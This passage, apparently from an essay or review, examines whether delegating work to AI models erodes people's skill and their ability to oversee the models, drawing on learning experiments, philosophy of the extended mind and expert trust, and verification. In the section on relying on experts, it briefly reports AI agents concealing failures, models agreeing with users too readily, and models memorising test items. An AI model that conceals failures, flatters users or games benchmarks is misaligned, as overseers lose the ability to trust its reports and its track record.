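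In looking for adenomas, doing the work and judging the tool's work are nearly the same. If the tool marks a harmless fold in the bowel, the doctor can look at the spot and dismiss it. But to catch an adenoma that the tool has missed, the doctor has to find it unaided, and that skill may have faded. Likewise, the analyst has to think of the missing step in the hospital's analysis without help.

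## Whether people learn a skill while a model does the work

A doctor who trained with a detection tool from the first day may never have learned to find adenomas unaided. Tsim and colleagues call this never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill that training should have produced. They mention a second-year hospital doctor whose AI-written note was flawless, but who struggled to explain its reasoning. Unlike an experienced doctor whose skills have faded, a doctor who never learned to search can't remember what a careful search was like, and may not suspect that anything is missing.

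Never-skilling matters for oversight because the people now learning a job will later oversee the models that do it. Bainbridge reported the same concern about later generations of plant operators. Beginners can also fail to learn a skill without using AI themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites economic models in which companies automate entry-level tasks, removing the work that taught junior staff their unwritten skills. Early studies have found that companies adopting AI hire fewer junior staff.

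Overseers don't need every skill, so the most useful evidence comes from tests of the ones they do need. For example, a programmer who never memorizes a library's commands may still be a good judge of code that uses it.

Good work done with a model is also easy to mistake for learning, so tests of learning, like tests of deskilling, must compare what people can do without AI before and after they use it. Fan adds that the later tests should include new problems and come after a delay. Suppose a trainee analyst can solve 40 of 100 problems alone, 90 with a model's help, and 50 alone three months later. The trainee has learned to solve 10 more problems, although the model's help raised the score by 50. If similar trainees who practised without a model can now solve 65, using the model reduced the trainee's improvement by 15 problems.

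### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment with software engineers that Lenharo's survey cites. Shen did the work on an Anthropic fellowship, and Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had no commercial interest in their result.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people with more than a year's experience programming in Python. Most had been programming for at least four years. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, could search the web, and was told to work as fast as possible. Half of them, chosen at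 random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked.

Participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested three abilities that Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI-written code: debugging, to find out why code fails; code reading, to check what it does before anyone uses it; and understanding the library's concepts, to judge whether the code uses the library as its designers intended. The quiz did not ask anyone to write code, partly because people can easily fix syntax mistakes with a search. It is therefore closer to oversight than most tests of learning are, although nobody had to review an agent's work.

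The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The group without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. Anthropic reports that people with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed the second task, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance. They think making more mistakes helped people without AI learn more. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some errors were only mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs tasks, and fixing them meant learning something the quiz tested. This explanation is plausible, but the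 experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
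| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may have chosen differently from weaker ones, so we can't conclude from these averages that AI does no harm to people who ask it good questions.

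The results could look the same even if the way people used the assistant made no difference. Suppose half the participants would have scored 85 percent without AI and the other half 49 percent, which gives the average of 67. If the stronger half asked questions, the weaker half delegated, and both lost 16 points, they would score 69 and 33, just like the real groups. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign people to different ways of using the assistant.

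Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but did about equally well on the quiz. This suggests that extra effort alone is not enough for learning. Participants chose whether to paste or retype, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it would be surprising if copying out code taught people much about how it works.

The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the quiz did not measure what people would remember a month later. Participants earned a flat fee and would probably never need Trio again, so they had less reason to learn it than they would have had in a job. Several in the AI group said they wished they had paid more attention. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because an agent requires even less from its user than a chat assistant does, but they did not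 test one.

In the first of their early trials, 35 percent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. An employer who simply tells trainees to practise without AI may have the same problem.

### Students practising mathematics

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned students to different kinds of help. The experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They spent four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics.

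One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give answers. The last group used a tutor built on the same model but told to give hints instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary chatbot** | 48% higher | 17% lower |
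| **Guided tutor** | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. If those students averaged 60 points on the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot would average about 50. The programmers' scores differed by 17 percentage points, which is a larger relative drop (about a quarter).

Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both tools had worked very well. The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but as Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, it did not make them measurably better at mathematics either. Their exam results were about the same as they would have been with a textbook.

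Because students did not choose their tool, this is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters than the programmers' usage patterns are. Both tools also used the same model, so other developers could make a similar change without waiting for a better model. The study found no significant harm from the tutor, but it could have missed a small loss.

The exam tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could judge someone else's solutions. These abilities overlap in mathematics, where a person can often check an answer by working it out again. The experiment covered only a few weeks of material, so it does not show what happens to students who use a chatbot throughout their education.

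Other studies give some indication of how long the effect lasts. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. This is what one would expect if some students were handing in a model's answers and learning less, though other things may have changed over the same period.

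### Brain activity during essay writing

A much-publicized study of essay writing offers weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with a language model, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote under the same condition for three sessions while scalp sensors recorded their brain's electrical activity. For a fourth session, 18 participants returned. Those who had used the model now wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools now used the model.

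Kosmyna and colleagues measured how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was connected. They reported the strongest connections in people who wrote unaided and the weakest in people who used the model. Model users also struggled to quote from their own essays and felt less ownership of them. When they wrote unaided in the fourth session, some of their connections were still weaker. They conclude that relying on a model may build up a "cognitive debt", a harm to learning that appears later.

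In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the original study's design required about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study had 54, and only 18 in the final session. Some comparisons between essays on the same topic used two to four essays per group.

The researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or accounted for chance findings. If there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the final session. In that session, participants returned to topics they had already written about and no group kept its original tool, so Stanković and colleagues think familiarity with the topic could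 explain some of the results.

The study cannot show that using a language model damages the brain or makes people worse at writing or thinking. Weaker connections might mean that people paid attention to different things, used another strategy or felt less motivated. The amount of brain activity probably depends on whether people compose the essay themselves. Showing such harm would require testing everyone's unaided writing before and after the sessions, and comparing model users with people who had practised without one.

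Model users' trouble quoting their essays is easier to interpret, because people find it harder to remember sentences they did not write. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used no tools, so outside help did not always weaken memory. The model users' difficulty is a reason to doubt that people who sign a model's report know what it says, but it is weak evidence about whether they could have written the report themselves.

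### Learning that lasted

Some people do learn from working with AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose software suggested replies during live chats. On average they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and new and less skilled workers gained most. As mentioned earlier, employees at this call centre kept some of their speed when the software stopped working. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the best ones, which suggests that they had learned good habits from the software.

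Tsipursky warns that the study covered one kind of work at one company, and that the outages are weaker evidence than a long experiment would be. Nobody tested whether the workers could recognize a bad suggestion. A new employee might learn from the assistant how to write an excellent apology and still not notice when the assistant quotes the wrong refund policy.

Two randomized experiments that Fan reviews provide firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an assistant. On a supervised test without AI, those participants scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain things. People who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. As with the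 programmers, people chose how they used the assistant.

In the other experiment, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. The participants improved by nearly a standard deviation on most measures. The experimenters had decided that the AI would coach and the participants would do the work.

Research in schools has also had mixed results. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 Stanford University review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 20 of more than 800 papers. Students did better work while they had AI, but the results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Tools that guided students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots.

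The Stanford group's November update, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 such papers. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that the update found some uses of AI more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, and the review warns that its findings may not apply to American schools in general.

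The economist David Deming has also become more hopeful. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he recalls that at the start of the year, the few good studies he could find clearly showed that unrestricted AI harmed learning. After reading more than 75 studies, he found "some cause for optimism".

Some of the more enthusiastic claims about AI in education deserve less weight. Several recent papers that pool the results of many studies rate it highly, but *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a new review that describes these papers as fatally flawed. Fan cites one pooled analysis that found large gains in performance from using ChatGPT, but such gains can accompany a loss in learning, as they did for the Turkish students.

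### Attempting the work before seeing the answer

In most of the successful cases, learners had to produce, predict or explain something before they saw an answer. Kumar's participants wrote their own responses before the AI assessed them. The programmers who asked only about concepts had to turn the explanations into working code. *AIEd Research Weekly Update #6* (AI in Education Knowledge Base, 2026), a digest of recent research, reports that students did better without help after tutoring that made them reason first than after using AI that gave them answers. The worst results came from people who could get a finished solution immediately. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments Fan also reviews, found that AI help lowered later unaided performance mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

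Psychologists explain this with an idea older than language models, which Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call "desirable difficulties". Recalling something, monitoring one's own progress and correcting mistakes make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. A model that removes these difficulties makes practice more pleasant, but the person may learn much less.

Before the agent runs the analysis in the hospital example, a supervisor could ask a trainee to write down which patients it should include. A trainee who writes "everyone who has had thirty days to return" will see that the agent also included patients discharged more recently. One who writes "everyone discharged after the change" has made the same mistake as the agent, but can learn from it when the supervisor points it out. A trainee who only reads the finished report has no prediction to check against it, and may feel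 that the analysis was obvious.

People can also learn when they see the model's answer first. The two programmers with the highest scores had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it. The customer-support workers also saw the suggested reply first, but they still had to decide whether to use it. They then saw how the customer reacted, which may have taught them which suggestions worked. So people seem to learn when they do some of the thinking that they will later have to do alone. Attempting the work first reliably makes them do that thinking, because a person who already has the answer can easily skip it.

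Making the work harder does not always help either. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students AI feedback over a semester, either as direct advice on what to change, as questions that prompted reflection, or as both. The odds that students revised their work were nearly three times as high with direct advice as with questions alone, and students who received both revised most often. Beginners often could not turn the questions into improvements. A trainee who has never analysed hospital data may get nothing from being asked whether a comparison is fair, because they don't yet know what could make it unfair.

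None of these experiments controlled how much people thought. Fan points out that someone assigned a tool that gives hints may read them passively, while someone assigned an ordinary chatbot may examine its answers closely. The thinking probably makes the difference, since so many studies have similar results, but no experiment has shown this directly.

Many students do not seem to choose the kind of help that teaches them most. Fan cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations, about 47 percent of which were "direct", meaning that the student asked for a result and got it with little further discussion. Some of those students may have studied the result carefully afterwards, which would not appear in the conversations.

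*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that neither more years of study nor more experience with generative AI led students to use it more responsibly. The paper also raises the possibility that students who delegate their thinking become less able to do it alone, and so delegate more. Teachers may be able to interrupt such a cycle by choosing which AI tools students use. AI in Education Knowledge Base's *AIEd Research Weekly Update #5* (2026) reports that AI tools built by instructors raised scores on supervised exams across 19 universities.

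## The case that using a tool need not cost comprehension

Most experiments on skill and learning take the tool away and test what people can do alone. This may be the wrong test for people who expect to keep the tool, just as we don't judge carpenters by what they can build without a saw. If understanding can depend on a tool in the same way, people could delegate thinking to a model without losing understanding. People also rely on experts, compilers and calculators, apparently without losing control of their work. Some heavy users of language models think they can keep their understanding by choosing which decisions to delegate.

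### Thinking with a notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that thinking can happen partly outside the head. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place. Everyone would call this thinking if it happened in the brain, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call it something else because it happens on a screen.

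In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

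On this view, an analyst who can explain the hospital's figures whenever they have a model open may understand them. Testing the analyst without the model would be like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he had never known the address.

Clark and Chalmers do not think every handy source of information is part of someone's mind. They point to four features of Otto's case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant.
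- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were less sure the last feature is necessary. They thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting.

A language model can have the first two features for someone who uses it all day, but the third is a problem. Margondai and colleagues point out that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas people should not automatically accept what a model tells them. They conclude that someone who uses a model well is consulting it rather than extending their mind with it. The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments who followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers resembled Otto more than a careful user would,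 but would have made worse overseers.

Models usually lack the fourth feature too. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but a model composes a new answer that its user has never considered, and the company that runs the model can replace it overnight. Developers can narrow this gap by having a model draw on documents the user already knows. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot that searches 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages before it answers. They asked whether the chatbot itself was an extended system and concluded that it was not. Although the model still writes the answer, the software also lists the passages it found, so a user who knew Clark's work could compare the answer with its sources.

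Defenders of the extended mind can reply that Otto's notebook is the wrong standard. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who think a tool can extend thinking by complementing the brain, even if it works differently. Margondai and colleagues prefer a similar idea, Hernández-Orallo and Vold's "AI extenders", which does not require users to accept everything automatically. This describes careful use of a model much better. But users who have to judge what the model offers need enough understanding to do so, and the theory no longer explains how they could manage without that understanding.

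Other philosophers doubt that using a tool ever makes it part of the mind, and *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces this objection back to the earliest responses to Clark and Chalmers. Oversight does not depend on who is right, because a model can help someone understand without being part of their mind. It matters more whether the person would notice when the model is wrong.

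Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. They say this twin believes the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks to the wrong place. If a model is part of an analyst's thinking in the same way, its mistakes become the analyst's own beliefs. People can catch mistakes in their own memories by checking an outside source such as a map, and the analyst could likewise catch the model's mistakes by checking the patient records or asking a different model. But an analyst who can explain the work only with the agent's help can't explain it after halting the agent, which is when the managers are most likely to want an explanation.

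Clark himself does not seem to think every use of AI extends the mind for the better. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that in 2025 he applied the theory to generative AI and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep outside help from damaging a person's own thinking. People would not need such habits if delegation never reduced their understanding.

### Relying on experts

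People relied on things they did not understand long before they had language models. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists some of his beliefs for which he has no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence themselves, as long as they have good reasons to think someone else has it. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

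Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes an article on particle physics with 99 authors. Others spent about 50 person-years on the equipment, and then about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. None of them were theorists, so they could not have revised the theory if the results had required it. According to Hardwig, either a person can know something without having the evidence or even fully understanding it, or the knowledge belongs to the whole group and to nobody in particular.

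If these physicists did not completely understand their own article, it seems unfair to demand that an analyst understand everything in a model's report. Before anyone used a model, the hospital's managers relied on an analyst whose statistics they could not follow. Replacing some of that analyst's work with a model's might not reduce the managers' understanding.

This argument works only if trusting a model is as reasonable as trusting an expert. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can help a non-expert decide which of two experts to trust: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what others say about their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

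Goldman thinks two experts' arguments can help even a listener who cannot follow them, because the listener may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. But he warns against judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Speed and smoothness are an even worse guide to how well informed a model is, because models reply that way to almost anything.

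Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman compares experts to clones when they agree because they all follow one leader, since more of them add little evidence. Suppose three advisers each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question in 1,000. If they are copies of the same model and always make the same errors, all three will be wrong on one question in 10. Models from different companies fall in between, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

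An expert's interests can also give non-experts a reason for distrust. Hardwig allows people to reject an expert's opinion if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks these faults matter more to outsiders than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly. A model earns no fees, but its developer wants people to keep using it, and training on users' approval can make it agree with them too readily. Researchers have also caught AI agents concealing failures. People who cannot test a model's arguments therefore have some of Hardwig's reasons for caution.

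Models have an advantage in track records. Testers can give a model thousands of problems with known answers, while most patients know very little about how their doctor's past cases turned out. But test results may not apply to new work. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models could find the faulty file in a program from a description of the fault alone, and did so far more often for programs in a well-known test than for others. This suggests the models had memorized parts of the test. A model's abilities are also uneven, so success at one task is weaker evidence of success at a similar task than it would be for a person. When a new version replaces the model, users cannot assume that the old record still applies.

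A track record is also hard to build when nobody finds out the right answer. For such cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes testing individual recommendations. The tests assess whether the model's behaviour supports a recommendation throughout the situation, only in some versions of it, beyond it, or not at all. A manager could learn from them that a recommendation depends on a detail nobody has confirmed. However, a model can make the same wrong recommendation in every version, and the paper itself distinguishes whether there is support for relying on a recommendation from whether the recommendation is correct.

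Accountability is harder to replace. A doctor can lose a licence, and Hardwig notes that scientists react with horror when they discover a fraud in their field, because they cannot check most of the work they depend on. A model has no licence or career to lose. Its developer can lose customers and lawsuits, which is a good reason to prevent scandals but a weaker one to prevent a small mistake in one hospital's report.

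*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that when we trust what someone tells us, we usually rely on them to be responsive to our needs as well as competent. A good analyst who knew what the managers planned to do with the figures would probably mention the export date without being asked. A model might do this too, but only if someone had told it the date and the plan.

Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that widespread delegation could break. The hospital's directors trust the managers, the managers trust the analyst, and the analyst trusts the agent. If the analyst has stopped looking at the records, the chain ends with an agent that had the file but not the export date. Among the 99 physicists, somebody understood each part of the experiment. If every analyst hands the same part of the work to models, there may be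 no one left who understands it, even though each analyst's choice was as reasonable as trusting a colleague. Hardwig's argument is therefore a good defence of an individual's decision to delegate, provided that enough other people still do the work themselves.

### Compilers and calculators

Early programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Most programmers now write in more readable languages, and many use a compiler, a program that translates their code into machine code. Few of them read the translation. They did not lose control of their programs by ignoring it, and probably gained some, because they could focus on designing much larger programs. Perhaps language models are the next step, and people will write instructions in English and ignore the code.

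The comparison is weakest on specification, the precise statement of what a program is supposed to do. The rules of a programming language settle what nearly every statement means, so programmers who understand their own code know what the machine code should do without reading it. English has no such rules, so "Compare returns before and after the new procedure" leaves open what to do about patients discharged last week. An analyst who writes the code decides this, or at least writes a line that shows what they overlooked. If a model writes the code, the model decides, and the analyst has to read the code or ask to find out what it chose. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents are useful partly because people can specify less, but that this also makes unforeseen actions more likely.

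Compilers are also deterministic, in that the same compiler with the same settings normally turns the same code into the same instructions. A model may write a different program each time it gets the same request, because developers usually add some randomness to its choice of words. Removing the randomness would not make a model much like a compiler, though, because programmers also need to predict what a change will do. Someone who changed "returns" to "readmissions" in the request might still get a program that counted different patients.

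Finally, compilers and models make different kinds of errors. Compilers have faults, but many people use the same compiler, so when somebody finds a fault, the developers can fix it for everyone. Programmers whose programs misbehave can therefore usually assume that the mistake is in their own code. A model's mistake may occur in only one program, where nobody else will come across it.

Some people can explain how a compiler works, even if most of its users cannot. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because their users lack the time or training to understand them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because nobody could understand them. Compilers are opaque only in practice, whereas Wood and Rebera consider large models opaque in both ways.

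They still think people can use such systems responsibly if they have good judgement and a minimal knowledge of what the system does. Suppose a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard can see on the video that the person has no weapon without knowing why the system made the mistake. If the same system could fire a weapon by itself, it might do so before anyone could look. The guard is also in a better position than the hospital's analyst, because the video shows what the system got wrong, while the patient file may not contain the date that would reveal the agent's mistake.

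A defender of the compiler comparison could reply that people should write better specifications. The analyst could tell the model to count only patients who had thirty days in which to return, and use automatic checks to confirm that the program does so. The analyst would then have better reason to skip reading the code. This is a good reply. Programmers who stopped reading machine code still had a precise idea of what the program should do, and an analyst who can write that instruction has already understood the problem that the agent missed.

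Calculators provide better evidence than compilers because researchers have tested their effects on learning. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. A tool can therefore take over part of a person's work without making the person worse at it.

But people who use calculators choose the calculation themselves. Someone who wants to know what share of 1,200 patients returned has to decide which patients to count and then divide 150 by 1,200, and may notice a slip if the display shows 1.25 instead of 0.125. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might have different effects because it takes over composing an argument as well as storing information and doing arithmetic, though they regard this as a hypothesis with limited support. The school experiment in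 Turkey fits the hypothesis, since only the chatbot that gave students answers measurably harmed their learning. A language model is most like a calculator when its users still have to work out how to solve the problem.

### Keeping the decisions

Some programmers try to use agents in this way. In the 2026 blog post *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer Edward Yang (ezyang) described coaching junior colleagues who asked how to get better at reading the large amounts of code their agents produced. Yang argued that people who treat an agent's output as someone else's code to review have "already lost the game", because reviewing was hard even before AI. He advised them to decide how they want the code to look and make the agent write it that way. If something makes no sense, they should make the agent justify it instead of trying to accommodate it.

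Yang tells people who want to understand every line of code to treat the model as "a really fast typist" rather than an independent teammate. Despite its title, the piece does not advise leaving code unread. People don't usually complain about reading code they have just written, and an agent's code becomes easier to read the more the user was involved in making it. Yang advises beginners to spend some time approving each edit to learn what models do, but says experienced users can accept edits automatically. Yang also advises people who work out where code should go by typing it to keep doing so, at least at first.

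The method depends on the programmer knowing what they want. An experienced programmer who asks for a particular structure can see at once that the agent has produced a different one. A beginner may not have a structure in mind, and asking the agent to justify its choice may not help, since a model can produce a convincing justification for a bad choice. Beginners also fixed far fewer of the hidden defects in Dissanayake's experiment than advanced programmers did. Yang's advice that beginners start by reading everything therefore seems right, but they also have to learn what good code looks like.

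In 2023, some AI alignment researchers proposed another way for people to keep directing research, which they called cyborgism. They preferred it to handing research over to agents, partly because making models into better agents seemed dangerous. A researcher would work with a model trained only to continue text, using software that displays several continuations as the branches of a tree. The researcher would pick a promising branch, cut off those that go wrong, edit the text and ask for more. The model would contribute ideas that the researcher might never have had, but only the researcher would have goals. Proponents also expected researchers who spent many hours doing this to develop a feel for what the model would do.

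A user following Yang starts with a plan and rejects whatever does not fit it, while a user following the cyborgism proposal may start with only a rough question and find a direction by choosing among the model's suggestions. The cyborgism approach is more useful for exploring new ideas, but it makes control harder to judge. A researcher who picks one of five continuations has made a choice, but the model produced all five, and the best idea may not have been among them. One reader of the proposal objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of such a partnership. Another, who had worked this way, described losing any sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text.

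The proposal's supporters admitted that most of their evidence was anecdotal. They also foresaw that people would be tempted to record the researcher's choices and train a model to make those choices instead, which would turn the arrangement back into delegation. Most AI companies have since put their effort into agents.

Both methods are plausible ways to use a model without losing understanding. But they are poor counterexamples to the claim that handing over thinking erodes understanding, because they have people hand over less of it. Yang delegates the typing but still does the design. This takes longer than letting an agent run, and Yang accepts that discovering something new about a problem still has to happen "at human speed". A programmer whose employer counts finished features may not be able to work this way.

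### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects on thinking are real but modest, and will shrink as people learn how far to trust agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, people may need no special method, and one designed for today's users would address a temporary problem.

The history of earlier tools gives this view some support. Few people now think that literacy made anyone stupid, though Plato condemned writing for doing the work of memory. A well-known 2011 study found that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up, but Margondai and colleagues report that parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.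 This does not show that technology protects anyone, because people with healthy minds may simply find it easier to use. Satellite navigation, however, does seem to harm spatial memory, which was worse in habitual users and declined faster over three years.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. Judging a web page is much easier than following a plan with many steps while the agent carries it out. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. As further evidence, they cite users' reports of failing attention and the brain recordings of people writing essays with a model, but the recordings are weak evidence.

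Their distinction holds for agents that delete files or send messages. It applies less well to chatbots, which, like search engines, return something for the user to evaluate, although a chatbot usually gives one finished answer while a search engine offers several pages to compare. The distinction also leaves room for some adaptation by users. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests they have learned something about when it goes wrong.

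How well people adapt probably depends on how soon they discover mistakes. Someone who opens a web page can often see within seconds whether it answers the question, and so learns which sites to trust. Participants in Jones's experiments learned to distrust an unreliable model when they were told the right answers, but not otherwise. A programmer whose agent breaks a website will hear about it the same day, but the hospital's managers might not discover their agent's mistake for a year, and by then they would probably be using a different model.

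## Checking a model's work without understanding it

People might be able to oversee work they do not understand if they have a reliable way to check it. A manager who can confirm that an output is correct does not need to follow the reasoning behind it, and losing the skill to produce the output would matter much less. This would weaken the premises that correcting a model requires understanding and that nothing can replace understanding once people lose it.

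### When checking is easier than producing

A person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two, even if they couldn't have solved it, by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error by hand, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The gap in difficulty between finding and checking an answer grows with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where checking a proposed answer takes a split second but finding one is practically impossible.

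These checks work even if the solver is incompetent or dishonest. Someone who distrusts a model and doesn't know how to factorise numbers can still safely check and accept its factors, as long as they understand why multiplying them shows whether they are correct. So for some work, the premise that correction requires understanding is close to false.

Other work is harder to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. He includes some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code can take as long as writing it. Other tasks take far longer to check than to do. A diet of bison and broccoli is quick to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

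Someone who understands a task can prepare a way for many others to check the work without understanding the task. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and a thorough set of tests lets people check many programs in much the same way. But the check is only as good as the answer key or tests. In Dissanayake's experiment, the automatic checks caught none of the hidden defects.

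Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best with many quick and reliable grades. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) likewise reports that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. If they are right, a model's record will look best on work that people can check. Users may then trust it too much with work they cannot check, where it is probably weaker.

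### Hidden flaws and vague goals

Wentworth, who compared people delegating research to the client who wanted seven perpendicular lines, thinks work is easy to check much less often than it seems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts this with the view he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that checking is generally easy, so delegation generally works.

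Wentworth's evidence comes from products in his own house. He expects that if he thoroughly researched one of them, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He did not know to look for the flaw when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix it.

A vague goal causes a different problem. Suppose Wentworth wants the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, but he cannot write those values down precisely. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best would not help, because he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

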